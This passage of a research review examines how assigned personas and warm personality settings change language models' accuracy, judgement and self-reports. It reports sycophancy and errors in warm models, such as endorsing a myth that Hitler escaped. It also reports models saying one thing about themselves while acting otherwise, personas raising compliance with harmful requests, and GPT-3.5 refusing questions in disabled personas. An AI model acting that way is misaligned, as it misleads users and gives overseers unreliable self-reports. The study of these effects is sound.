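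The most favourable recent results come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They gave 20 models expert roles along with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and tested them on seven sets of questions. They placed the role before the question, after it or on both sides. They report gains of up to 44 points and recommend putting the role before the question.

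The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B, whose score on AQuA rose from 23.2% with a plain request for step-by-step reasoning to 67.3% with a role. The role probably didn't improve the model's mathematical ability. AQuA questions have five options, so the lower score is close to the 20% expected from guessing. But the same model solved 86% of the word problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that require a written number as the answer, so it should not have needed to guess on AQuA.

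The scoring method is a more likely explanation. A program searched each reply for the first token that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. The program has more chances to pick the wrong letter in a long reply, and a role can change how the reply begins or ends. GPT-4.1 seemed to lose 13 points on AQuA when the prompt only asked it to think step by step, which also looks more like a scoring problem than a loss of skill.

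The effect nearly disappears on GSM8K, where the role Khan and colleagues selected for each of five OpenAI models changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points compared with the bare question. The researchers tried all eight roles on GPT-4o-mini before choosing the best, which may have inflated the gains on other tests. If the roles were equally useful, with a true accuracy of 70% on the 254 AQuA questions, the best would score about 4 points too high by chance. GPT-4o-mini gained 11 points, so chance may explain part of the gain but not all of it.

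Hu and colleagues scored their MMLU test by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and counting the most probable letter as its answer. This avoids formatting errors, but it also prevents the model from working through a question in writing, as a chatbot normally could. The losses in their table therefore measure a persona's effect on an immediate choice of letter, and they might be smaller if the models could write out their answers.

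### Models trained to reason

That limitation is most serious for models trained to reason before answering. Two models in the table, R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, were distilled from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, by training on reasoning text it generated. Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona, relevant or not, raised these models' MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science. They think the extra text in the prompt activates reasoning patterns the models learned from R1.

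On MMLU, by contrast, matched expert personas lowered R1-Llama's accuracy from 53.1% to 50.5% and R1-Qwen's from 52.6% to 34.4%. Distillation clearly didn't prevent R1-Qwen's large drop. But both models had to choose a letter without reasoning first, the situation their training prepared them for least. Their MT-Bench gains were also uneven, and R1-Qwen's average across all eight categories fell from 6.78 to 6.73.

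Distilled models imitate another model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, a program can give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied whether RLVR makes models less sensitive to personas.

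The study measured sensitivity to personas with a stability score, which divides a model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. A model that gets 30% with its worst persona and 60% with its best scores 0.5, and a model that no persona affects scores 1. The study used 16 personas, including a maths expert, a kindergartener, a carpenter and someone "dumb and lazy".

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Qwen3 models had stability scores between 0.88 and 0.97, compared with 0.50 to 0.93 for the Llama models and 0.50 to 0.92 for the Gemma 3 models. Overall ability doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B both solved between 60% and 70% of the problems under most personas, but their stability scores were 0.97 and 0.70.

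Oh and colleagues connect Qwen3's stability to RLVR, although only the largest Qwen3 model they tested was trained this way directly, and the smaller ones were distilled. The stability may have another cause, since Zheng and colleagues had already found two models from the previous Qwen generation insensitive to all 162 of their roles. But Hu and colleagues found that a different set of personas lowered one of those models' MMLU score by several points.

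#### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of training, Oh and colleagues trained copies of the same Llama 3.1 8B model on GSM8K by different methods. One copy learned to imitate worked answers, and another went through standard RLVR. A third, called PerMix-RLVR, received the same rewards as the second but saw a randomly chosen persona with each problem. None of the 16 test personas appeared in training. The table gives the results on MATH500.

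| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Imitating worked answers | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| Standard RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

Standard RLVR raised accuracy by about 4 points but narrowed the gap between the best and worst personas only from 17.4 points to 15.6. Adding personas to the training reduced the gap to 7.6 points, almost entirely by raising accuracy under the worst persona. Imitation also produced a high stability score, but mainly by lowering accuracy under the better personas, so a stability score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

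The mathematics behind the method shows why rewards for correct answers could help the weakest personas most. Let μ be the model's chance of a correct answer under some persona before training. The training includes a penalty, whose strength is β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the new accuracy is

A(μ) = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ), where k = e^(1/β)

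This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by k, whatever the persona. Suppose k is 9 and the model starts with 30% accuracy as a kindergartener and 50% as a mathematician. The kindergartener's odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or 79% accuracy, and the mathematician's rise from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. The stability score rises from 0.6 to 0.88 because the mathematician had less room to improve. If the model never gets a problem right as a kindergartener, μ is zero and there are no correct answers to reinforce.

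The formula assumes that training includes personas. Standard RLVR leaves them out, so its benefits may not carry over to a persona that pushes the model into an unfamiliar style. They carried over poorly to programming, where standard RLVR slightly lowered the stability score on the easy problems in a coding test, from 0.741 to 0.721, while PerMix-RLVR raised it to 0.767. But PerMix-RLVR did worse on a much harder mathematics competition, averaging 3.8% compared with 5.8% for standard RLVR.

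#### Staying in character

A model can also become stable by ignoring the persona. Oh and colleagues had an AI judge compare solutions written by two models playing a kindergartener. The judge rated the solutions of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, more childlike in 50% of comparisons and those of Qwen3 32B more childlike in 33%. In their controlled experiment, standard RLVR lowered the score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06, while PerMix-RLVR raised it to 3.41 and also improved accuracy, so the two aims need not conflict.

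Staying in character can produce a wrong answer. When the untrained Llama model, playing a kindergartener, was asked to find the distance between two points on a graph, it replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10." The test counts this as a mathematical failure, but the persona could equally have changed the model's conduct rather than its mathematical ability, as when the librarian persona refused to write code. A tester could check by asking the model to drop the character and answer again in the same conversation.

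### The personas closest to a personality mode

Four of the 16 personas that Oh and colleagues tested describe a temperament instead of a job or a level of education. They are the closest thing in these studies to commercial presets. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500 with each of the four, and with two occupations for comparison.

| Persona | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easygoing, relaxed and friendly | 71.8% |
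| Clever, witty and humorous | 72.2% |
| Questioning and sceptical | 71.3% |
| Dumb and lazy | 67.5% |
| Maths expert | 71.8% |
| Master carpenter | 72.6% |

The friendly persona matched the maths expert, and the carpenter was slightly ahead of both. These are averages over five runs, which typically varied by about a point, so the differences among the top five are negligible. The study didn't test this model without a persona, so it can't rule out a small loss common to all the personas. But it gives no sign that a friendly or witty manner makes a model of this size worse at mathematics than a serious manner does.

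Only the "dumb and lazy" persona clearly lowered the score, and its prompt asked for answers "without much effort or detail". That instruction may have cut working the model needed, as a concise mode might, or the model may have answered badly to fit the "dumb" role. Testing "dumb" and "lazy" separately would help distinguish these explanations.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, among the strongest models in these studies, both date from spring 2025. Many frontier models released in 2026 would solve nearly all of these problems, so an expert role could improve their accuracy only slightly. To detect a loss of accuracy, a tester would need to use harder problems and let the models reason at their normal length. A good exam score would still not show that a mode is reliable in conversation, since models trained to be warmer have kept their MMLU scores while making more errors elsewhere ("Warm and agreeable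 personas and sycophancy").

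## Personas in judgement, strategy and action

A persona that leaves a model's maths score unchanged could still make it accept a weak argument or take a bad gamble. Researchers have tested for such effects by giving models social identities, political views and temperaments, then asking them to reason, weigh evidence, play games or carry out tasks. Some personas changed the model's decisions substantially, while others mainly changed how it described itself.

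### Reasoning under an assigned identity

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 social identities, such as a physically disabled person, a religious person and a lifelong Democrat. The models answered questions from 24 test sets on subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and programming, where none of these identities should matter. The researchers concentrated on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They wrote the persona instruction in three ways and ran each wording three times.

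When told to answer as a physically disabled person, GPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower than as an able-bodied one, a relative drop equivalent to accuracy falling from 60% to 40%. As a religious person, it scored 69% lower on college chemistry than as "a human", a persona that did about as well as no persona. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, GPT-3.5 answered that it does not.

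Refusals caused many of the errors. In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer, sometimes saying that a physically disabled person could not do calculations. Those refusals are a change in conduct, but accuracy also differed between personas on questions that the model attempted under both. In one of the largest gaps, the model scored 39% lower on college mathematics as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, although that figure comes from a single run.

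One of the three instructions was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona. This required the model to infer what such a person would know, and GPT-3.5 evidently relied on stereotypes. Asking it not to stereotype made little difference. Adding relevant expertise to the persona, such as using a physically disabled historian for history questions, narrowed the gap considerably.

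GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four models, scored significantly lower on at least one test set with 42% of the personas. But each persona was tested on 24 sets, so false positives at a rate of 2.5% per test could alone produce a figure of about that size. The 42% is therefore weak evidence of widespread harm.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, looked for similar effects in agents, models that act in a series of steps, such as issuing commands or buying products. They gave three models 23 personas based on gender, origin, religion or profession. The largest loss was in a card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2% with no persona to 45.0% with the persona of someone from Africa. Scores for operating a computer and querying a database usually changed by only 2–5%.

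Stereotypes can explain only some of the drop in card-game scores. Scores fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and racial or geographic persona, and Qwen3 did worst as a white person, dropping from 61.7% to 37.9%. The researchers introduced each persona with a short exchange in which the model agreed to help, but they left that exchange out of the baseline. Some of the drop may therefore come from the exchange, or from playing any role.

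### Political personas and the weight of evidence

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one wants instead of the one the evidence supports. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on political motivated reasoning and found that what they call base models did not behave as people had. A political persona may supply the motive these models lack. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that models given political personas judge evidence by how well it fits their assigned identity.

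In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with persuasive messages. Models playing a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Left- and right-leaning personas made endorsements more polarised, particularly for messages that used these techniques.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a political message from the effect of its named author. It uses 1,075 posts, with names removed, by three Spanish party leaders: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged the posts while playing 791 personas, whose descriptions covered their lives and values but not their party or ideology. Each persona saw the same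 post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name.

The model rated each post −1 for reject, 0 for neutral or +1 for support. The effect of a name was the rating with the name minus the rating without it. Adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered the rating by 0.10 on average, equivalent to one post in ten moving from support to neutral. Adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19.

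Personas differed in ways the averages don't show. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each persona to place itself on a left–right scale. Those on the left penalised Sánchez's name least and Abascal's most, while those on the right penalised Feijóo's least and Sánchez's most. On every topic except corruption, the name of the leader closest to the persona's ideology generally reduced support for a post only slightly or not at all.

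The general dislike of named politicians may come from gpt-oss-20b itself, but the split between left and right must come from the personas, since the posts and names were the same for every persona. The personas therefore changed the model's judgement, though not necessarily for the worse, because a speaker's identity can be a fair reason to doubt a promise.

A political persona can shift a model's opinions without making it any more or less responsive to the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked five models to comment on 450 short news items while playing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing American. In some conditions they also gave the user's political identity, opinion or both. Three AI judges rated each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

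The choice of persona explained between about 11% and 25% of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user shifted those positions. For example, if a conservative user moved the model from −1 to +1 when it had no persona, a similar user might move its conservative persona by the same two points, from +4 to +6.

### A strategy game

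Games offer a harder test, because a player has to act on its priorities and can lose. For *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) built PERIL, a world-conquest game similar to the board game Risk. Players place armies, attack neighbouring regions and move their units, and whoever occupies the whole map wins.

Before each game, the language model helped set weights from 0 to 100 for a list of rules of thumb, such as attacking only with at least twice as many units as the defender. During play, software chose each move by scoring the legal moves with these weights and drawing one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The experiment therefore tested whether a persona changes a plan made in advance, not how well a model adapts during a game.

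The researchers turned personas into weights in two ways. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the rules and chose the numbers itself. In the questionnaire method, it answered a series of statements in character, such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Each answer added or subtracted one or two points from the rules that the researchers had linked to that statement. If a rule received a positive share r of its possible points, its weight became

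w = 5 + 47.5r

where 5 is the default. A rule with 40% of its possible points would have a weight of 24, nearly five times the default.

Fifty personas then played two-player games, and the researchers rated them with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess's Elo ratings. With GPT-4 and the questionnaire, a geopolitical strategist had the highest rating in the first run, 28.08, and a young child laughing at a street performer had the lowest, 18.64. The researchers did not publish win rates, but if they used TrueSkill's standard settings, a gap that size means the strategist would beat the child in more than nine games out of ten.

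However, the ratings of individual players are unreliable. The rankings of the questionnaire players in two runs had a correlation of only 0.28, and a persona with a fear of throwing things away came fifth in the first run. The pattern across all 50 personas is better evidence. Another model had rated how strategic each persona sounded. With the questionnaire, these ratings had correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 with performance in GPT-4's two runs, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 with the direct method.

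Licato and colleagues conclude that simply asking a model to act as a persona may not produce realistic differences in its decisions. The direct method did produce some lasting differences, since its two rankings correlated at 0.52. But the researchers apparently had GPT-4 generate the weights only once, so weights that differed by chance would also have lasted from one run to the next.

The questionnaire may also have supplied some of the strategy. GPT-4 drafted the statements, the researchers edited them, and the links to the rules were fixed, so the model only had to decide whether a strategist would agree with each statement. The tournament had no player without a persona, so it can't show whether the strategist played better than the default or the child played worse.

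### What models report and what they do

The strongest evidence that personas change only the surface comes from studies that compare a model's answers about itself with its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) measured self-description with two standard psychological questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals.

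To measure behaviour, the researchers adapted tasks that psychologists use with people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told that some cards win points and others lose them, then chooses how many of 32 to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then gets the same dilemma with an opposing opinion from the user, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

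The questionnaire scores of 12 models without special personas poorly predicted their behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people would predict, which is close to chance.

The researchers then wrote three versions each of an agreeable persona and a self-regulated one. They estimated how well each score predicted whether the model had a persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52 (e^3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (e^0.03), though one version of the agreeable persona did produce a small but statistically significant rise in sycophancy. The self-regulated persona had no significant effect on risk-taking in any version.

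The change in self-description is easy to explain, because the researchers built the personas from words associated with each trait, and a model whose prompt calls it kind and cooperative can just repeat that description on a questionnaire. The lack of change in behaviour is more informative, but the researchers observed it on only two tasks, in models that didn't reason before answering. Personality traits also predict particular acts only weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

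Much of the same team addressed that last problem in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, such as whether they planned to turn the cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 on tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, similar to the figure for people. The Big Five questionnaire still predicted almost nothing.

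Much of this agreement came from the model's earlier answers, which were still in the context. When the researchers moved the questions to a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, although the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Adding personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and the correlation for honesty fell further, to 0.38. Personas could still affect behaviour in ways that the models' self-descriptions don't reflect.

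In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used activation steering instead of prompting. This method adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs. They derived some patterns from descriptions of a risk-taking personality and others from the model's own riskier and safer choices in a task. They tested them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

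Patterns based on general personality descriptions clearly changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly changed their risk-taking in none of 40. Patterns based on the models' own choices changed risk-taking in all 16 tests but had little effect on self-reports. The researchers could combine patterns to make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks.

### Personas that do change actions

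Other experiments contradict the strict view that personas change only style. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which agreeable personas led GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in repeated rounds of this game. In the study by Han and colleagues, agreeableness had barely affected sycophancy.

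A likely explanation is that "agreeable" almost describes the action itself, which is to cooperate, while a self-regulated player could turn over five cards or fifteen and still fit the description. *The Story Shapes the Agent* by Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) supports this idea with a more direct test.

Researchers wrote three investigation games with the same underlying structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft in a mansion. In each, the model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played as ten personas, each a style of learning, such as methodical, decisive or sociable.

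The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer one and ran more tests in the mansion one. In two of the three stories, the action they favoured tended to go with lower success.

Personas still mattered within each story. In the medical story, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the effects rarely carried over to other stories. Software trained to recognise the personas from their behaviour in one story identified them in another 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

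The personas with the most consistent effects across stories pointed to a particular action. "Prefers learning through conversation" led models to talk more in every story, while a persona that favoured high-level thinking had no consistent effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the action words in one of the most consistent personas with abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

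A persona tends to change a decision when its description is relevant to the options. For example, a political persona is relevant to a politician's post, and an "agreeable" one is relevant to whether to cooperate. This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. The PERIL questionnaire linked the persona to the decision by asking about specific tactics, which the model had to work out for itself under the direct method. When the description is broad and the task is only distantly related, as with self-regulation and a card game, the persona may affect only how the model describes itself. The card-game losses that Cao and colleagues found don't fit this explanation, unless the introductory exchange in their study caused the losses.

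### Long conversations and reworded prompts

Even a persona that changes behaviour at first may fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were everyday requests, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points and asked test questions from there, to compare each model's behaviour early and late in the conversation.

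The models gradually lost their characters' style and knowledge, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the baseline, the same model with no persona. They lost both faster in the conversations about everyday requests. At first, models with personas also complied with more harmful requests than the baseline, but this difference shrank as the conversations went on.

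These conversations were far longer than most. Earlier work found fading much sooner, though in an older model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Their proposed explanation, as described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the context grows. A 150-token persona makes up half of a 300-token context but only 0.25% of a 60,000-token one.

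The model's default character can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked internal activations over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed within the usual range for an assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's self-awareness. A playful mode might therefore become more like the default during a long coding session, and the default itself may change during an emotional conversation.

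Starting a new conversation largely removes the problem of fading. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers asked models to play people with different levels of ADHD characteristics, and repeated each condition in many separate conversations. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in the models' self-reports and 89.5% in observers' ratings. Differences between repeated conversations accounted for only about 7%. These figures measure how consistently the models expressed a persona, which the risk-taking experiments found is different from acting on it.

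Changing the wording of the prompt has less predictable effects. In *NetworkGames* (2025), researchers replaced their personality descriptions with official ones from the company behind the Myers–Briggs test, and largely the same types remained more cooperative. But *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that results on multiple-choice questions were so unstable that the choice of prompt format could reverse a study's conclusions about personas. Results were least stable on mathematics questions. Gupta and colleagues also found that one of their three instructions increased the disabled persona's average loss by about a third. Results based on a single wording of the persona and the task are therefore tentative.

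### From identities to Friendly and Cynical

None of these experiments tested a commercial preset such as ChatGPT's Friendly or Cynical, and these presets are unlikely to cause the large losses in reasoning that Gupta and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues used personas describing kinds of people about whom GPT-3.5 had learned stereotypes, and they instructed the model to stay true to those personas. Friendly describes a manner and implies nothing about how well the speaker knows a subject such as chemistry.

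The political results apply only partly to personality modes. Friendly and Cynical aren't tied to a party, so there is no obvious reason for either to favour one side on taxes or immigration. But cynicism is partly a belief about other people's motives, so a cynical mode may judge a company's apology or a charity's appeal more harshly. Researchers could test this with the method Yeste and colleagues used, showing the same statement with no author, under a company's name and under a regulator's, and comparing how much each name changes the rating in Cynical, Friendly and the default. If Cynical changed only the wording, the names would have the same effect in all three.

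A friendly mode is more likely to matter when a chatbot acts for the user. If agreeable personas cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a friendly agent might also concede more when it negotiates a refund or a rent increase. This is a guess based on a simple game, and an explicit instruction to get the lowest price might outweigh the persona.

The full text of a preset probably matters more than its name. OpenAI's Efficient prompt bans unrequested features. Because the ban names an action, it should affect the model's work on many kinds of task, much as "prefers learning through conversation" did in the three games. A prompt that only called the model efficient might do little more than shorten its sentences.

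To check whether a personality mode changes a chatbot's advice, users can compare what two modes recommend over repeated new chats. This is more useful than asking the chatbot, which can't settle the question. A model in a candid mode will probably describe itself as frank whether or not it gives franker advice, because personas change self-description more easily than anything else.

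## Warm and agreeable personas and sycophancy

A friendly persona did as well as an expert one on competition mathematics, but those problems didn't include an upset user or a mistaken opinion, and ordinary conversations often include both. People soften bad news and tell white lies to spare someone's feelings, and a model with a friendly persona may do the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and counted how many more mistakes the models made. They also ran a smaller experiment with system prompts, which are closer to how a personality mode works.

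### Fine-tuning five models to sound warmer

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to be warmer while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They defined warmth as expressions of empathy, words such as "we", an informal manner and validating language. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

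The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, as a chatbot would, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Fine-tuning for warmth raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 points, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 questions.

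They then repeated the questions with a remark from the user attached, such as an expression of sadness or a false belief ("I think the answer is London", after a question about the capital of France). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
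| A relationship with the chatbot, such as closeness | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 11-point gap for false beliefs is not all due to sycophancy, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief. The extra sycophancy is the difference between the two gaps:

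(warm − original, with a false belief) − (warm − original, without one) ≈ 11 − 7 = 4 points

The original models also made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, and warmth made this tendency somewhat stronger.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes how an original model and a warm model responded when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model corrected the user and said that Hitler had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore this "intriguing piece of history together", said that many people believe he escaped, and added that there was no definitive proof. The warm model's reply is friendlier, but it also differs in judgement because it treats a settled question as open.

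### How the averages relate to "10 to 30 points"

Ibrahim and colleagues summarise their results as a rise of 10 to 30 points in error rates, but their overall average is below that range, and they don't explain how they arrived at the range. It probably describes particular combinations of model, task and added remark, some of which were much worse than average. Their chart for Qwen-32b, for example, extends to losses of 25 points. Of the averages in the table, only those involving sadness or a false belief exceed 10 points, and none reaches 13.

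The press coverage made the figure harder to interpret. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in an announcement that training chatbots to be warmer makes them "up to 30% less accurate", which differs from a drop of 30 percentage points. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly would fall to 49% if it became 30% less accurate, but to 40% if it lost 30 percentage points.

### What the controls rule out

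Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers tested other explanations, starting with whether the warm models had become less capable. On MMLU and GSM8K, which test broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

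These results suggest that the larger models kept most of their competence but used it less reliably in conversation. The test formats may matter too, since MMLU requires a letter and GSM8K a number, whereas the four main tasks let the models hedge, reassure or change the subject. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which features of a task trigger the loss.

Reply length explains very little of the warm models' higher error rate. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

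For the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

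This control has some gaps. It left out the two smallest models, including the one whose MMLU score fell. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one, so the cold training may have changed the model less. They also checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making the replies warmer, the models learned to soften corrections as well as sound friendly.

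#### An objection from neutral training

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights each on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and a third adapted the tone to the subject.

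Training on the original replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell by 9 points with either set. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower after training on the original replies than on the warm ones.

For models of this size, lower scores after warmth training are therefore weak evidence against warmth unless there is a neutral version for comparison. The experiment doesn't overturn the results for the larger models, though. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, a format in which Ibrahim and colleagues' larger warm models also showed little decline. The neutral data also consisted of replies from older versions of ChatGPT, and rewriting them may have improved them enough to hide some of the harm from warmth.

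### Warmth from a system prompt

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain the prompt's effects. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o a system prompt with the warmth instructions they had used to rewrite the training data.

The warmth prompt reduced accuracy in a similar way to fine-tuning, but the losses were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b.

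These are the largest losses, and the researchers give no average for the prompted models. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because with roughly 1,600 questions in each condition, random variation would usually move the difference between two error rates by only 1 or 2 points.

The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tested the prompt only on Llama-70b and Qwen-32b. The researchers added GPT-4o for the published version but didn't report its largest loss. Their GPT-4o chart extends only to about 6 points, so GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, seems to have lost the least.

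A friendly tone may not explain the whole effect, for two reasons. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, and a model told to validate a person may also endorse what that person believes. They also don't describe a cold or neutral prompt for comparison, so adding any persona text could have caused some of the loss. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer personas lowered MMLU scores even when they described experts.

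#### A second set of warm prompts

Shi and colleagues tested the same warmth prompt and seven others on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four formed a scale, from a minimal prompt that asked for direct answers without emotional language to an extreme prompt that strongly prioritised emotional connection. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell steadily along this scale, from 91.5% to 84.6%. With the prompt from the earlier study, its score on general knowledge fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of the second drop may come from how the model worded its answers, because the researchers required an exact match with a reference answer.

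The earlier study's prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%. The researchers think the longer prompt made Llama more likely to write out its reasoning. In their baseline prompt, they instructed Llama to answer directly, which may have made it less likely to do this, as a concise mode can. The gain therefore doesn't show that warmth improves mathematics.

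Another prompt instructed the models to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini stayed within 1.1 points of its baseline in mathematics and got its best general knowledge score. How much warmth lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on where the instructions apply it. A chatbot could sympathize with someone upset about failing an exam, then solve the exam problems as it normally would.

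None of the eight prompts reduced sycophancy much. On questions where the user's self-description pointed to a preferred answer, GPT-4o-mini gave that answer at least 89.0% of the time and Llama at least 77.2%. These high rates left little room for a warmer prompt to increase sycophancy.

### Agreeable characters

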